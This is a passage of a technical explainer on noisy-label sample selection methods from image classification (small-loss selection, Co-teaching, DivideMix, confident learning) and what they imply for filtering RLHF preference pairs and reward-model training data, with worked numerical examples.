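# What noisy-label sample selection methods teach about filtering preference and reward data

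## Preference data, reward models and the points where data are filtered

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful in conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any answer a score that stands in for human judgement. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

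Human judgements contain mistakes, so developers filter them. In a typical preference dataset, an annotator reads two answers to a question and marks one as better. One common filter uses a model trained on many such judgements to score both answers, and discards the judgement if the rejected answer scores higher. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button. But the annotator may instead have noticed a false step in a fluent proof that the model failed to detect, in which case the filter removes the kind of example most useful for training the model. The filter can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the scores, which are the same in both.

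Researchers in image classification faced this problem earlier. They often train networks on photographs of which some are mislabeled, and one family of methods, sample selection, drops the examples that a network fits badly. These methods have known faults, which may recur when developers apply similar rules to preference and reward data.

### Kinds of label noise

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of work on images, sorts label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Under uniform noise, the chance is the same for every image and all wrong labels are equally likely, so a careless worker is as likely to label a dog "fish" as "cat". If the error rate is τ and there are c classes, an image gets the right label with probability 1 − τ and each wrong label with probability τ/(c − 1). Under class-dependent noise, the chance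 depends on the true class, so dogs may be labelled as cats more often than as fish, but all photographs of dogs have the same chance of each error. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the photograph, and annotators mislabel a blurred photograph of a dog more often than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) calls instance-dependent noise the more realistic kind.

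A preference between two answers has only two possible labels, so an error flips the label. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) models uniform noise with a single noise rate below one half (at one half, the labels would carry no information). Noise would be class-dependent if annotators tended to click on the first answer, because the errors would then run mostly in one direction. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that preference noise is typically instance-dependent, since complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. If they are right, filtering by a model's score is less reliable, because the pairs most likely to be mislabeled are also pairs the model is likely to get wrong.

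Some errors also follow a pattern. Pan and colleagues mention language models that act as judges and favour long but factually wrong answers. The pattern matters for filters because random errors contradict the rest of the data, while a bias toward long answers is consistent across thousands of pairs, and a model can learn it.

People can disagree about a preference pair without either label being wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where, for example, one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too wordy. A filter that uses disagreement to find mistakes will flag these ambiguous pairs too.

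### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, and that the label records only that one was better than the other.

To turn such comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b is

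P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it.

The reward margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the loss

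−log σ(margin).

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show some pairs from a public dialogue dataset in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, with margins averaged over ten reward models. In one pair, the user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one complies. The margin is 9.16, which gives a loss of about 0.0001. In another, the user wants a running routine, and both responses only ask what kind of running or programme the user means. The margin is 0.0027 and the loss is 0.69, the value when both responses are equally likely to be preferred. A third pair, on how to study for a test, has a margin of −5.86 and a loss of 5.86, and Wang and colleagues class it as an incorrect preference.

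The loss also determines how strongly each pair affects the model during training. It weights each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(margin), which is practically zero for the address pair and 0.997 for the pair about studying. Pairs with very negative margins therefore do damage when their labels are wrong, which is a reason to remove them. When their labels are right, there is an equally strong reason to keep them, because the model learns almost nothing from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

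### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before preference training. A coefficient β sets the price of straying. For any reward function r, the best possible language model π under this goal has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each response y to a prompt x, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, the equation reads

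r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z would take a great deal of computation, since it sums over every possible response. But it cancels, because it depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards.

DPO replaces the separate reward model with an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the language model's probability for a response and the reference model's. It uses the same loss as reward model training, −log σ(margin), where the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14.

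Any model trained with DPO can therefore grade preference pairs, including those meant for its own further training. It can serve as the selector, the model whose loss, score or vote determines which examples stay.

### Rewards from a model or a verifier

In the last step of RLHF, the language model writes answers, a reward model or verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A verifier, often used for mathematics and code, is a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. *DAPO* (2025) describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its verifier is the simplest kind, giving a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise.

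Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm for this step. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

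### Four points at which data drop out

Between the first annotator and the finished model, developers discard data at four places.

| What the filter removes | Signal it uses |
|---|---|
| Annotators | Qualifications, quality checks, inconsistency of a person's answers |
| Preference pairs | Disagreement among annotators, or a model's margin or loss |
| Sampled answers | The reward model's score |
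| Training problems | Pass rate: the share of sampled answers that the verifier accepts |

HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 human-labelled pairs from NVIDIA, shows the first two in operation. Its prompts come from people's real conversations with chatbots, and two different language models wrote the responses to each prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 annotators took part. They needed a relevant degree to label science questions and work experience in software engineering to label code. Quality control then removed under-performing annotators. Other filters at this stage check whether a person's answers are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, defend the idea behind these filters. They argue that people readily answer questions on which they hold no opinion, so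 developers should ask whether a response is a preference at all before averaging it with others. However, removing an annotator discards all of that person's labels, including the correct ones.

Three to five annotators judged each HelpSteer3 pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The NVIDIA team kept the three votes that agreed most with each other and excluded the pair if those votes lay more than 2 points apart. They then averaged the three votes and rounded to a whole number. If the votes were −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the team would drop the last two, and the pair would enter the dataset as a clear win for the first response. Votes of −1, 1 and 1 average to a third, which rounds to zero. The team releases such ties but does not train reward models on them, even though two of the three votes here favored the second response.

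Those rules compare people's judgements with each other, but pair filters can also compare a label with a model's preference, as in the opening example. Two groups interpret nearly the same signal from such a comparison differently. Wang, Zheng and colleagues treat a clearly negative mean margin as a sign of a wrong label. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and have each model compute the loss on the half it has not seen. After three such splits, they rank all pairs by average loss and train only on the easier pairs, which have lower loss. Since the loss falls as the margin rises, the pairs they discard have low or negative margins. Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs are not necessarily mislabelled, and that many are simply too difficult for the model.

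Developers can use a trained reward model to filter the language model's own output. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes, the language model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the best. Developers can select the top answer to each prompt, which keeps every prompt, or the top answers overall, which can drop some prompts. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers each, the five highest-scoring answers include two to one prompt and none to the prompt whose best answer scored lowest.

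At the fourth point, the data are problems with checkable answers rather than preference pairs. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* therefore discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full, a rule called dynamic sampling. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) restates the rule as keeping a group if the standard deviation of its rewards is above zero.

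The groups that dynamic sampling discards would have taught the model nothing, but whether a group is unanimous depends partly on luck. With 16 answers per problem, the number used in *DAPO*, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time yields 16 failures, and is dropped, on 44% of attempts. For a problem solved 2% of the time, the figure is 72%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues on these grounds that dynamic sampling biases training towards problems of middling difficulty, and proposes drawing more samples for the hard ones instead. A problem dropped by dynamic sampling can still return later, but many developers also filter once, before training begins. Lambert gives a typical rule, which is to keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This permanently removes a problem solved 10% of the time, even though its groups would often have contained a right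 answer to learn from.

### Three faults to look for

The first fault is the loss of hard but correct examples, which have the right label but which the selector fits poorly. This problem is older than deep learning. Song and colleagues note that data-cleaning methods for earlier kinds of classifier "overly" remove correctly labelled examples along with mislabelled ones. To detect the fault in preference data, someone has to check which labels are right without relying on the selector, which is much harder for a choice between two essays than for a photograph of a dog.

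Filters can also shrink rare groups. Each group's retention rate, the share of its examples that a filter keeps, measures this loss. Rust, a programming language, accounts for 1.1% of the code pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, or roughly a hundred pairs. A filter that kept half of the dataset but only a fifth of the Rust pairs would leave about twenty of them, and the overall retention rate would not show it. The groups at risk can be topics, languages, styles of answer, or annotators with a minority view.

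The remaining fault, confirmation bias, builds up over time because a selector keeps the data that agree with its mistakes and then trains on those data. Suppose a reward model slightly favours long answers and drops some of the pairs in which the annotator chose the shorter response. The longer response wins more often in the pairs that remain, so retraining on them strengthens the bias, and the model drops more in the next round. If the filter runs only once and the selector is not retrained on the result, it can pass its errors on to another model but cannot amplify its own.

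## How small-loss selection separates right labels from wrong ones

*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a large image network can memorise an entire training set even when the labels are random. Small-loss selection works only because this memorising takes time. With enough training, the network fits wrong labels as closely as right ones, and its loss no longer separates them.

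*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, and found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. Thousands of photographs of dogs labelled "dog" share fur, ears and muzzles, so they all change the network in a similar direction. If one dog is mislabelled "fish", other examples don't reinforce that label, because the other dogs are labelled "dog" and real fish look nothing like it. Early in training, the network therefore predicts "dog" for that photograph too.

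A classifier's loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the example's label in the dataset. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a loss of about 3.0. Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest losses as correctly labelled and trains only on those.

The period of training in which small-loss selection works can be short. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing half of the labels with random ones. The network's test accuracy peaked at 84.9% and fell to 55.2% by the end of training, by which point it had memorised many of the wrong labels.

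### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks at once, with the same design but different random starting weights. Training proceeds in batches, and each batch goes through three steps:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest.
3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

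The share of the batch that each network selects depends on the epoch T, meaning the number of passes through the training data:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the noise rate. At the start both networks use everything, since they have not yet memorised anything. The share then falls in equal steps until the tenth epoch, and stays at 1 − τ. With a noise rate of 0.3, it is 0.85 at the fifth epoch and 0.7 from the tenth onwards.

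The following batch of ten uses invented losses. The algorithm has no access to the second column.

| Image | Label | Loss in network A | Loss in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2 | right | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 3 | right | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 4 | right | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | right | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 6 | right | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 7 | right | 2.40 | 1.90 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.80 | 2.60 |
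| 9 | wrong | 3.10 | 2.90 |
| 10 | wrong | 3.50 | 3.30 |

After the tenth epoch, each network selects seven examples. Network A selects images 1 to 6 and image 8, whose wrong label it has begun to memorise. It leaves out image 7, an unusual but correctly labelled photograph. Network B selects images 1 to 7, which are all correctly labelled.

If A trained on its own selection, confirmation bias would reinforce its mistake on image 8. Under Co-teaching, A trains on B's selection instead, so the mistake is not reinforced. However, B now trains on image 8, which its own losses would have excluded. Han and colleagues expect B to weaken the error, because the two networks differ in which errors they filter out. The exchange does not correct a mistake that both networks make.

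Fixing the share for every batch is also an approximation. At a noise rate of 0.3, a random batch of ten contains exactly three wrong labels only 27% of the time. The approximation is better for the batches of 128 that Han and colleagues used, which would typically contain about 38 wrong labels, plus or minus five.

On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues gave half of the images a random wrong label. Ordinary training ended at 49% accuracy and Co-teaching at 74%. In a harder test, 45% of the images in each class carried the label of the next class, and ordinary training ended at 50% and Co-teaching at 73%. They also ran a version of MentorNet in which a single network selects its own data by small loss. It came within 3 points of Co-teaching on the random errors but fell 14 points behind on the patterned ones, so the second network helped more when errors followed a pattern. On CIFAR-100, with its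 hundred classes, Co-teaching raised accuracy under the patterned errors only from 32% to 35%.

These experiments gave the algorithm the true noise rate, which developers rarely know. Han and colleagues tested how much this rate matters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 45% patterned errors, dropping exactly 45% of each batch gave 88% accuracy. Dropping about 56% raised accuracy to 98%, although it must have removed many right labels, and dropping about 68% lowered it to 69%. Handwritten digits are repetitive, so losing some correctly labeled ones does little harm. The harm is likely to be greater in data where the examples with large losses include hard but correct ones that no other example can replace.

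### What the main variants change

**MentorNet** replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. A separate network receives each example's loss, the gap between that loss and a running average from recent batches, the example's label, and how far training has progressed. It outputs a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much the example counts. Jiang and colleagues train this selector on data where they know which labels are right. A selector trained on a small part of CIFAR-10 also worked on CIFAR-100, so the data need not come from the same task. During the first fifth of training, MentorNet drops examples at random, which gives the main network time to learn the common patterns before selection begins.

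*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) changes both how the cut-off is set and what happens to the rejected examples. It assumes that the losses come from two overlapping bell curves, one for right labels and one for wrong labels. At each epoch, the algorithm fits this two-component Gaussian mixture to the losses of all the training examples and computes the probability that each example belongs to the curve with the lower mean. Examples with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.5, keep their labels, so the method does not require a noise rate as input.

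The other examples lose their labels but stay in the training set as unlabelled images, and the two networks jointly predict new labels for them. DivideMix also adjusts the labels it keeps. Suppose an image is labelled "cat", the mixture gives this label an 80% chance of being right, and the network's prediction is 50% cat and 50% dog. The new training target is 0.8 × the original label + 0.2 × the network's prediction, or 90% cat and 10% dog. A further step then shifts the target more towards cat. As in Co-teaching, each network divides the data for the other.

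DivideMix needs the losses to form two groups. Li and colleagues found that the two groups often don't form under class-dependent noise, as when annotators confuse deer with horses. The network learns such errors within the first few epochs, and nearly all losses shrink towards zero. To prevent this, they penalise confident predictions during those epochs, which spreads the losses out.

*Combating noisy labels by agreement* (2020) describes **JoCoR**, which trains two networks on a joint loss and uses the same loss to select examples. The joint loss combines each network's ordinary loss with a measure of how far their predictions diverge. *On the Effects of Different Types of Label Noise* (2022) states the assumption that two networks will agree on most correctly labelled examples and are unlikely to agree on mislabelled ones. This is plausible for random errors but much less so for systematic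 errors, which both networks can learn from the same data.

**AUM** (area under the margin) replaces the loss with a margin averaged over all epochs. The margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest logit among the other labels, where logits are the raw scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities. With two possible labels, this is the same quantity as the reward margin of a preference pair. Because of the averaging, an example that the network fits late scores lower than one it fits early.

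*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) reports that up to 40% of the correctly labelled images in CIFAR-100 have a negative average margin, meaning that the network on average scores another label higher than the given one. A cut-off at zero could therefore remove many correctly labelled images. The method instead inserts fake examples that behave like mislabelled ones during training, and removes the real examples that score as badly.

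**Confident learning**, which the open-source package Cleanlab implements, estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong before choosing which to remove. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the method, and Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, set out its steps:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a network that has not trained on it, so that no network has memorised the labels it is checking.
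2. For each class, compute the average probability that the networks assign to it among the examples with that label. This is the class's threshold.
3. Give an example a confident label if its probability for some class exceeds that class's threshold. If several do, take the most probable.
4. Count how often each given label meets each confident label, and scale the counts to the size of each class. Disagreements are the estimated errors.
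5. Remove that many examples from each class, starting with those whose own label has the lowest probability.

The thresholds adjust for the network being more confident on some classes than on others. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. An image labeled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.65 counts as a likely error, but an image labeled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.8 does not, because the network usually gives dogs a higher probability than that. One can vary the final step, for instance by removing examples separately for each kind of confusion.

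### When a smaller loss implies a right label

All of these methods assume that right labels have smaller losses than wrong ones. Gui and colleagues proved that they do, under certain conditions. Their setting gives each image exactly one true class and assumes class-dependent noise. A table of the chances of each label, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "fox" |
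|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The theorem requires each number on the diagonal, which is the chance of a right label, to be larger than every other number in its row and column. The table meets this condition even though annotators mislabel most cats.

The proof begins with the ideal classifier, which has the lowest expected loss on the noisy data. For each image it outputs the actual chance of each label, so for a fox it outputs 0 for "cat", 0.45 for "dog" and 0.55 for "fox". Because each diagonal entry is the largest in its row, the classifier's top prediction is always the true class. The loss of an example is −log of the table entry for its true class and given label. Among images labeled "dog", dogs have a loss of −log 0.95, or 0.05, foxes 0.80 and cats 1.20. The right labels have the smallest loss because 0.95 is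 the largest number in the "dog" column.

The theorem compares losses only among examples with the same label, and the table shows why. A correctly labelled cat has a loss of −log 0.40, or 0.92, while a fox labelled "dog" has a loss of only 0.80. Even with an ideal classifier, a single cut-off of 0.85 for the whole dataset would discard every correctly labelled cat and keep every fox labelled "dog". This failure requires at least three classes. With two, the condition puts the probability of every right label above one half and that of every wrong label below it, so one cut-off separates them if the classifier is ideal.

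A second theorem covers real networks, whose probabilities differ from the ideal ones. If they differ by at most ε, right labels still have smaller losses as long as ε is less than half the gap between the two relevant entries. Among images with the label "fox", real foxes have an entry of 0.55 and cats 0.30, so ε must be less than 0.125. In Han and colleagues' test with 45% patterned errors, the entries are 0.55 and 0.45, so ε must be less than 0.05.

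Gui and colleagues derive a selection rule from these results. They train a network on all the data and record the loss of each example after every epoch. They then average each example's losses across epochs, because these fluctuate a great deal, and select the examples with the smallest averages within each label. As a precaution, they select slightly fewer than the noise rate suggests, for example 64% of a class with 30% wrong labels. They also adjust the selection to keep the class proportions from shifting too far.

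The theory predicts that ranking within each label helps most when classes have different noise rates, and the experiments support this. In one test on CIFAR-10, five of the ten classes had 40% wrong labels and the others had none, so 80% of all labels were right. Of the examples Co-teaching selected, 90.6% had right labels. Averaging the loss raised this to 92.0%, and ranking within each label to 95.0%. When errors were uniform across classes, averaging still helped, but ranking within each label added less than 0.2 points.

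### Where the guarantee lapses

The guarantee no longer holds if the selector is too far from the ideal classifier, which happens when the network has trained on too little data or for too long. Gui and colleagues trained networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a noisy dataset, and the selections became more accurate with more data. A network that has trained for too long can memorise a wrong label, and it then assigns that label a probability near one, whatever probability the ideal classifier would give it.

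The guarantee also fails when a particular wrong label is as common as the right one. A majority of wrong labels overall does not by itself break the condition. If 90% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are replaced with random ones, some replacements happen to be right, so 19% of the images have the right label and each wrong label accounts for 9%. The condition still holds, but the tolerance is again only 0.05, and real networks struggle. In this test, 47% of the examples that Gui and colleagues' rule selected had right labels, against 33% for Co-teaching. Errors that all go to one class are worse. When at least half of each class carried the label of the next class, many wrong labels had smaller losses than right ones because the network had learned to predict the wrong label. With only two possible labels, any wrong majority within a class breaks the condition.

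Finally, the theorem does not cover instance-dependent noise, which Gui and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose annotators label sharp photographs almost perfectly, but label 60% of blurred dogs and only half of blurred cats as "cat". If most photographs are sharp, the average labelling rates for each class easily satisfy the condition. But among blurred images labelled "cat", the ideal classifier has a loss of 0.51 on the dogs and 0.69 on the cats, so small-loss selection would choose the wrong labels before the right ones.

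Small-loss selection can still work in practice without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested Co-teaching on tissue images with instance-dependent noise. With half of the labels wrong, Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images and ended at 87% accuracy, against 57% for ordinary training. With 90% wrong, the network quickly memorised the errors, and both methods ended at about 15%. The first result is less reassuring than it looks, because hard images in this benchmark are no more likely to be mislabelled than easy ones. The image influences which wrong label it receives, but its chance of being mislabelled is drawn at random around the overall noise rate. People mislabel hard images more often, and that pattern should be the hardest for a loss-based filter to handle.

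### Selection methods in 2025 and 2026

Small-loss selection is still widely used, according to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026). Pan and colleagues, who work on reward models, also describe sample selection as a dominant strategy, but note that such methods often lack formal guarantees. Recent work mostly supplements the loss with other evidence. Some methods compare an image's label with those of images that the network represents similarly, and others look for disagreement between models trained in different ways. *ChronoSelect* (2025) argues that dividing data into only two groups misclassifies ambiguous examples near the boundary between classes. Its method sorts examples into three groups using the history of a network's predictions, and does not need to be given the noise rate. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection*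 (2026) warns that using difficulty scores alone risks confusing unreliable labels with examples that are merely hard to learn.

Li and Zhu's 2024 survey, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, ranked methods that reuse rejected examples as unlabelled data, as DivideMix does, above the rest. Results were more mixed in the medical benchmark published in December 2025, which compared ten methods under three kinds of noise. Co-teaching, then seven years old, was one of the two most accurate methods on average. But on datasets with real annotation errors, the best averages came from two methods that discard nothing. One changes the loss function, and the other restricts how the network's weights fit the noise. On one dataset with very uneven classes and 20% noise, Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training because it discarded some rare classes entirely.

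Pickler and colleagues measured how well the scores detect wrong labels, separately from the final model's accuracy. They had each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels in the dataset, then calculated the share of wrong labels it missed. The table gives this share for four cases with real errors. Two are versions of CIFAR-10N, the CIFAR-10 photographs labeled by human annotators, with one version labeled more carefully than the other. The other two are datasets of photographs from the web.

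| Dataset | Wrong labels | Last-epoch loss | Average loss | AUM | Confident learning | Margin of average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, more careful | 9% | 34% | 26% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10N, less careful | 40% | 16% | 17% | 13% | 17% | 13% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 32% | 32% | 29% | 38% | 28% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 44% | 36% | 38% | 45% | 35% |

The last column shows a new combination that Pickler and colleagues recommend as a default. It averages the network's probabilities over all epochs before taking the margin. Their results support using the whole course of training, though less clearly for the average loss in Gui and colleagues' rule, which helped in two of the four cases and made little difference in the others. No method was best on every dataset, and confident learning, despite its more elaborate estimates, was usually no better than the loss at the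 last epoch.

Human errors were also harder to detect than artificial ones. On CIFAR-10, the last-epoch loss missed 9% of the wrong labels when half of the labels were replaced at random, and 16% when 40% of the labels were human errors. We would expect this if people mislabel the images that are also hard for networks to classify. Results on random noise, which make up much of the early evidence for these methods, therefore overstate how well the methods detect real mistakes.

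Each method flagged exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, so for every wrong label it missed, it flagged a right one. Pickler and colleagues assume that an expert then checks the flagged examples, so a false alarm only wastes the expert's time. A filter that deletes flagged examples permanently loses the correctly labeled ones. On Food-101N, even with the best-scoring method in the benchmark, one in three deleted examples would have been correctly labeled.

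## How a preference pair differs from a labelled image

Preference pairs differ from labelled images in four ways that affect what a small-loss filter removes. The method itself needs almost no change, since reward model training also gives every example a loss. Having only two possible labels even seems to be an advantage, because in Gui and colleagues' theory one cut-off then separates right labels from wrong ones if the selector is close to ideal.

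### Close pairs attract the most errors

An image can be hard for a network even though nearly every annotator would label it correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference pair can't be hard for an ideal reward model and still be labelled reliably, because the true margin m between the two responses' hidden scores determines both the loss and the error rate. Annotators choose the response with the lower hidden score with probability σ(−m).

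| True margin | Chance that the label goes against it | Loss if the label agrees with it | Loss if the label goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The two losses in each row differ by exactly m, so the loss separates right labels from wrong ones well where errors are rare but poorly where errors are common.

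This kind of noise can occur even when annotators are careful. In a simulation, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the label the hidden scores alone would give. Bradley–Terry is only a model of how people choose, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

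Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with a true margin of 0.2 and 1,000 with a true margin of 3. Annotators will mislabel about 450 of the close pairs and 47 of the clear ones. Dropping all the close pairs removes about 90% of the errors, but also removes 550 correct labels and every example of a fine distinction.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that this trade may be worthwhile. Small networks trained on simulated comparisons made worse mistakes as the labels became more ambiguous, and the paper concludes that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. However, the experiment varied the amount of noise and did not compare removing close pairs with keeping them.

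Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They ranked its training pairs by mean margin over ten reward models, split the ranking into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, which suggests that many of the labels there are wrong. Models trained on the next two tenths, where margins were around zero, were right about half the time. A reward model evidently learns little from close pairs alone, though they might still help if it also trains on clear ones.

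Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the original ones on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54% of a group with margins near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins. We would expect this pattern if label errors become more common as the margin falls. But GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so this is weaker evidence than a careful human check.

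All of these margins are also models' estimates, so a margin near zero may mean only that the model failed to detect a difference, not that people are split. If 95% of mathematicians would prefer a sound proof to a fluent one with a false step, the true margin is 2.9, but a reward model that doesn't detect the false step might score the two proofs equally.

### A dissenting vote can carry information

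If nine annotators label a photograph "dog" and one labels it "cat", the "cat" label is probably a mistake. When annotators choose between two responses, the share of dissenting votes also measures how strong the preference is.

Suppose 70% of people would prefer response a to response b. The true margin is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If ten annotators split 7 to 3, the total loss is

−7 log σ(m) − 3 log σ(−m),

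which is smallest when σ(m) = 0.7. Training on all ten votes recovers the margin of 0.85. Now suppose that a filter removes the three dissenting votes as errors. The remaining loss, −7 log σ(m), is 2.2 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. The best-fitting margin is infinite. Filtering by agreement has preserved the direction of the preference and erased its strength.

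Many datasets have only one label per pair, so preference strength can't be measured by counting votes. The model has to infer it from similar pairs, which *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes as difficult. Filtering can erase the evidence of strength here too. If three labels in a group of ten similar pairs go against the majority, a filter that drops negative margins removes those three pairs, and the remaining seven agree completely.

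In practice the margins are finite but too large, because training stops and all the pairs share one model. DPO can have the same problem. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that when preferences are unanimous, the difference between DPO's implicit rewards tends to infinity whatever the value of β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes identity preference optimization, a variant that replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed margin. This keeps the margin from growing without limit, but it can't recover the strength of preference that the missing votes would have shown.

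Majority voting has a milder version of this effect. If nine people vote on the pair above, the majority will favour response a 90% of the time, and a model trained on majority labels will learn a margin of about 2.2 instead of 0.85. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove for a simple linear model that this exaggeration grows roughly with the square root of the number of labellers, while training on every individual label gives the right scale. They also find that majority labels are more robust when the assumed model of how people choose is wrong, which matters because Bradley–Terry is an approximation.

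Still, there is direct evidence that disagreement is useful in training. Kaufmann and colleagues rank pairs by how far their annotators agree, and train the reward model to give larger margins to pairs with more agreement. They tested this method on MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair. It scored 3.0 percentage points higher than ordinary Bradley–Terry training on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and matched the ordinary method's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators how strong their preferences were produced a gain of only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

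### Swapping the responses swaps the label

An image dataset can have a rare class, but preference labels cannot, because "a beats b" and "b loses to a" record the same judgement. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) use this symmetry in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* when measuring how well a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. They enter each pair twice, once in each order, and label one order 1 and the other 0, so exactly half of the labels are 1 whatever the data.

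Some image methods protect rare classes by ranking losses or setting thresholds separately for each label. These safeguards don't apply to preference pairs, because the label only records which response won. Some kinds of pairs can still be rare, such as those in which the shorter response won, those on uncommon topics, or those from annotators with minority tastes. Developers have to define these groups themselves before they can check how a filter affects them.

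Some of these groups depend on the label, and errors are then concentrated in the smaller one. Suppose 100 pairs each set a refusal against a compliant answer, and the refusal should win in 10 of them. If annotators flip a random 10% of the labels, 9 of the 90 pairs that the compliant answer should win will be recorded as wins for the refusal, and 1 of the other 10 will be recorded as a loss. The dataset then contains 18 wins for refusals, half of them wrong, even though the overall error rate is only 10%. A filter that deletes nine of the 18 has the same retention rate whether it removes the nine errors or the nine correct labels.

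### Some pairs have no single true label

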